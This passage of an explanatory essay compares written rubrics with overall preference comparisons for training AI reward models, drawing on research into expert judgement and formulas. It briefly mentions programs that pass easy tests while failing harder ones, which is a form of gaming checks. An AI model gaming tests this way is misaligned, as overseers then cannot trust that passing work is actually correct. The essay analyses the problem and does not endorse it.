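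Written criteria make such mistakes easier to find. Anyone can read the rule about social harmony and see what is wrong with it, while the same preference in a reward model would be spread across billions of weights. But reading a criterion can't reveal everything a system might do to meet it. Reading the two easy tests, for example, would not have warned anyone that some programs would pass them and fail harder ones.

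### Quality that people can't put into words

Developers adopted overall comparisons partly because people can often recognise good work without being able to say what makes it good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. The people choosing didn't have to define a backflip, whereas a rubric would have to describe the movement in advance and might leave out whatever makes a backflip look right.

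People also use this argument to avoid scrutiny. In 1970 Dawes proposed that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to allocate fellowship cuts, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition. Its members could evidently state their standards when they had to.

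Researchers can investigate whether people have valid knowledge that they can't state by looking at C, the lens model's measure of valid knowledge that a weighted sum leaves out. Dawes and colleagues wrote in 1993 that judges' departures from a weighted sum were consistently unrelated to accuracy. Later evidence is more favorable to intuition. C was positive on average for the experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, and Ganzach traced some of what Goldberg's clinicians knew to the scatter of the scores, although a formula could also use scatter once he had identified it.

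Ganzach needed the patients' diagnoses to tell that the clinicians' use of scatter reflected knowledge and that another pattern in their ratings did not. Both patterns would have looked equally expert to someone who had only the ratings. Labellers' comparisons usually come without anything like the diagnoses.

A reward model can learn patterns in labellers' choices that nobody has described, so in principle it can capture quality that a rubric would miss. There is little sign of this in the choices that Sharma and colleagues analysed, because a weighted sum of named features predicted them almost as well as a large reward model did. Part of the reason may be that labellers make mistakes, which limit how well any model can predict their choices. GPT-4 also marked the features, so some of its own unstated judgment may have influenced them. And the comparison measures only how well each method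 predicts people's choices, not whether the choices were right.

In the forecasting tournaments, which did have outcomes to check against, people's overall ratings of explanations predicted accuracy less well than a composite of measurable features. But in Kahneman's interviews, the overall judgment improved prediction beyond the scores for the parts. One difference is that his interviewers gave their overall scores after collecting and scoring the facts, while a labeller who compares two answers may go by a first impression.

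Researchers could measure labellers' tacit knowledge of AI outputs using problems with verified solutions. Labellers would score pairs of answers on a set of criteria, then choose the better answer overall in each pair. If their choices still predicted which answer was correct when both had equal scores, the labellers would know something that the criteria left out. If their choices predicted only what other people chose, the labellers would just have similar tastes.

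### Making the overall judgment last

People can contribute both stated criteria and an overall impression, and several methods combine the two. The simplest adds an expert's overall judgment to a formula as one more cue, so the expert's intuition has the same limited influence on every case. Kahneman did this in the army, and Yu and Kuncel list a general version, which Jack Sawyer called mechanical synthesis in 1966. Yu and Kuncel also suggest letting experts set their own weights and having a formula apply them, which keeps the experts' views about what matters and removes their inconsistency.

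In MIT Sloan Management Review, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend a looser procedure for business decisions. When a board is considering an acquisition, for example, each chapter of the team's report ends with a rating of how strongly its evidence favours the deal. The directors settle the ratings one at a time before discussing the deal as a whole and voting. Kahneman and his colleagues advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, because executives reject frameworks that leave no room for intuition and because the criteria may interact.

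The board's procedure protects the individual ratings from the halo effect, but the board can ignore them all in its final vote. The procedure therefore resembles letting experts override a formula, which made predictions worse in the MMPI and baseball experiments. The best evidence the article offers for the procedure in business is a venture capital firm whose members like it, and measuring its effect on their returns will take years. Batista quotes Kahneman giving stricter advice to a manager who makes the hiring decision alone, which is to skip the step of closing their eyes, add up the six scores, and hire whoever has the highest total, even if they like someone else better. In the army, the formula limited intuition to half of the total, but nothing limits the intuition of a manager who has the final say.

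Applied to AI outputs, the same idea would have labellers score the criteria first and then choose the better answer overall, with training on both the scores and the choice. The method that worked best in *Rubrics as Rewards* resembles the board's procedure more closely, because the judge reads the criteria and then has full discretion over the score.

Another hybrid derives a rubric from overall comparisons. An analyst lists features on which the answers differ, has people or an AI judge mark them, and fits weights to the labellers' choices, as Sharma and colleagues did. The result is a model of the judges that people can read. It will contain the labellers' shared errors, such as a preference for answers that match the user's beliefs, but a developer who finds that feature on the list can remove it or reverse the sign of its weight. Removing it leaves part of the error, because the labellers'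 preference for agreement will also have raised the weights of features that tend to accompany agreement, such as warmth.

A developer can also learn from disagreements between labellers' overall preferences and the rubric scores. When labellers consistently prefer an answer that scores lower on the rubric, as most would in the chest pain example, either the rubric lacks a criterion or the labellers share a mistake. Separate scores let the developer investigate each case afterwards. MIT Sloan Management Review claims this advantage for its procedure, because a company can see which ratings misled it and revise them, which it could not do with only an overall verdict.
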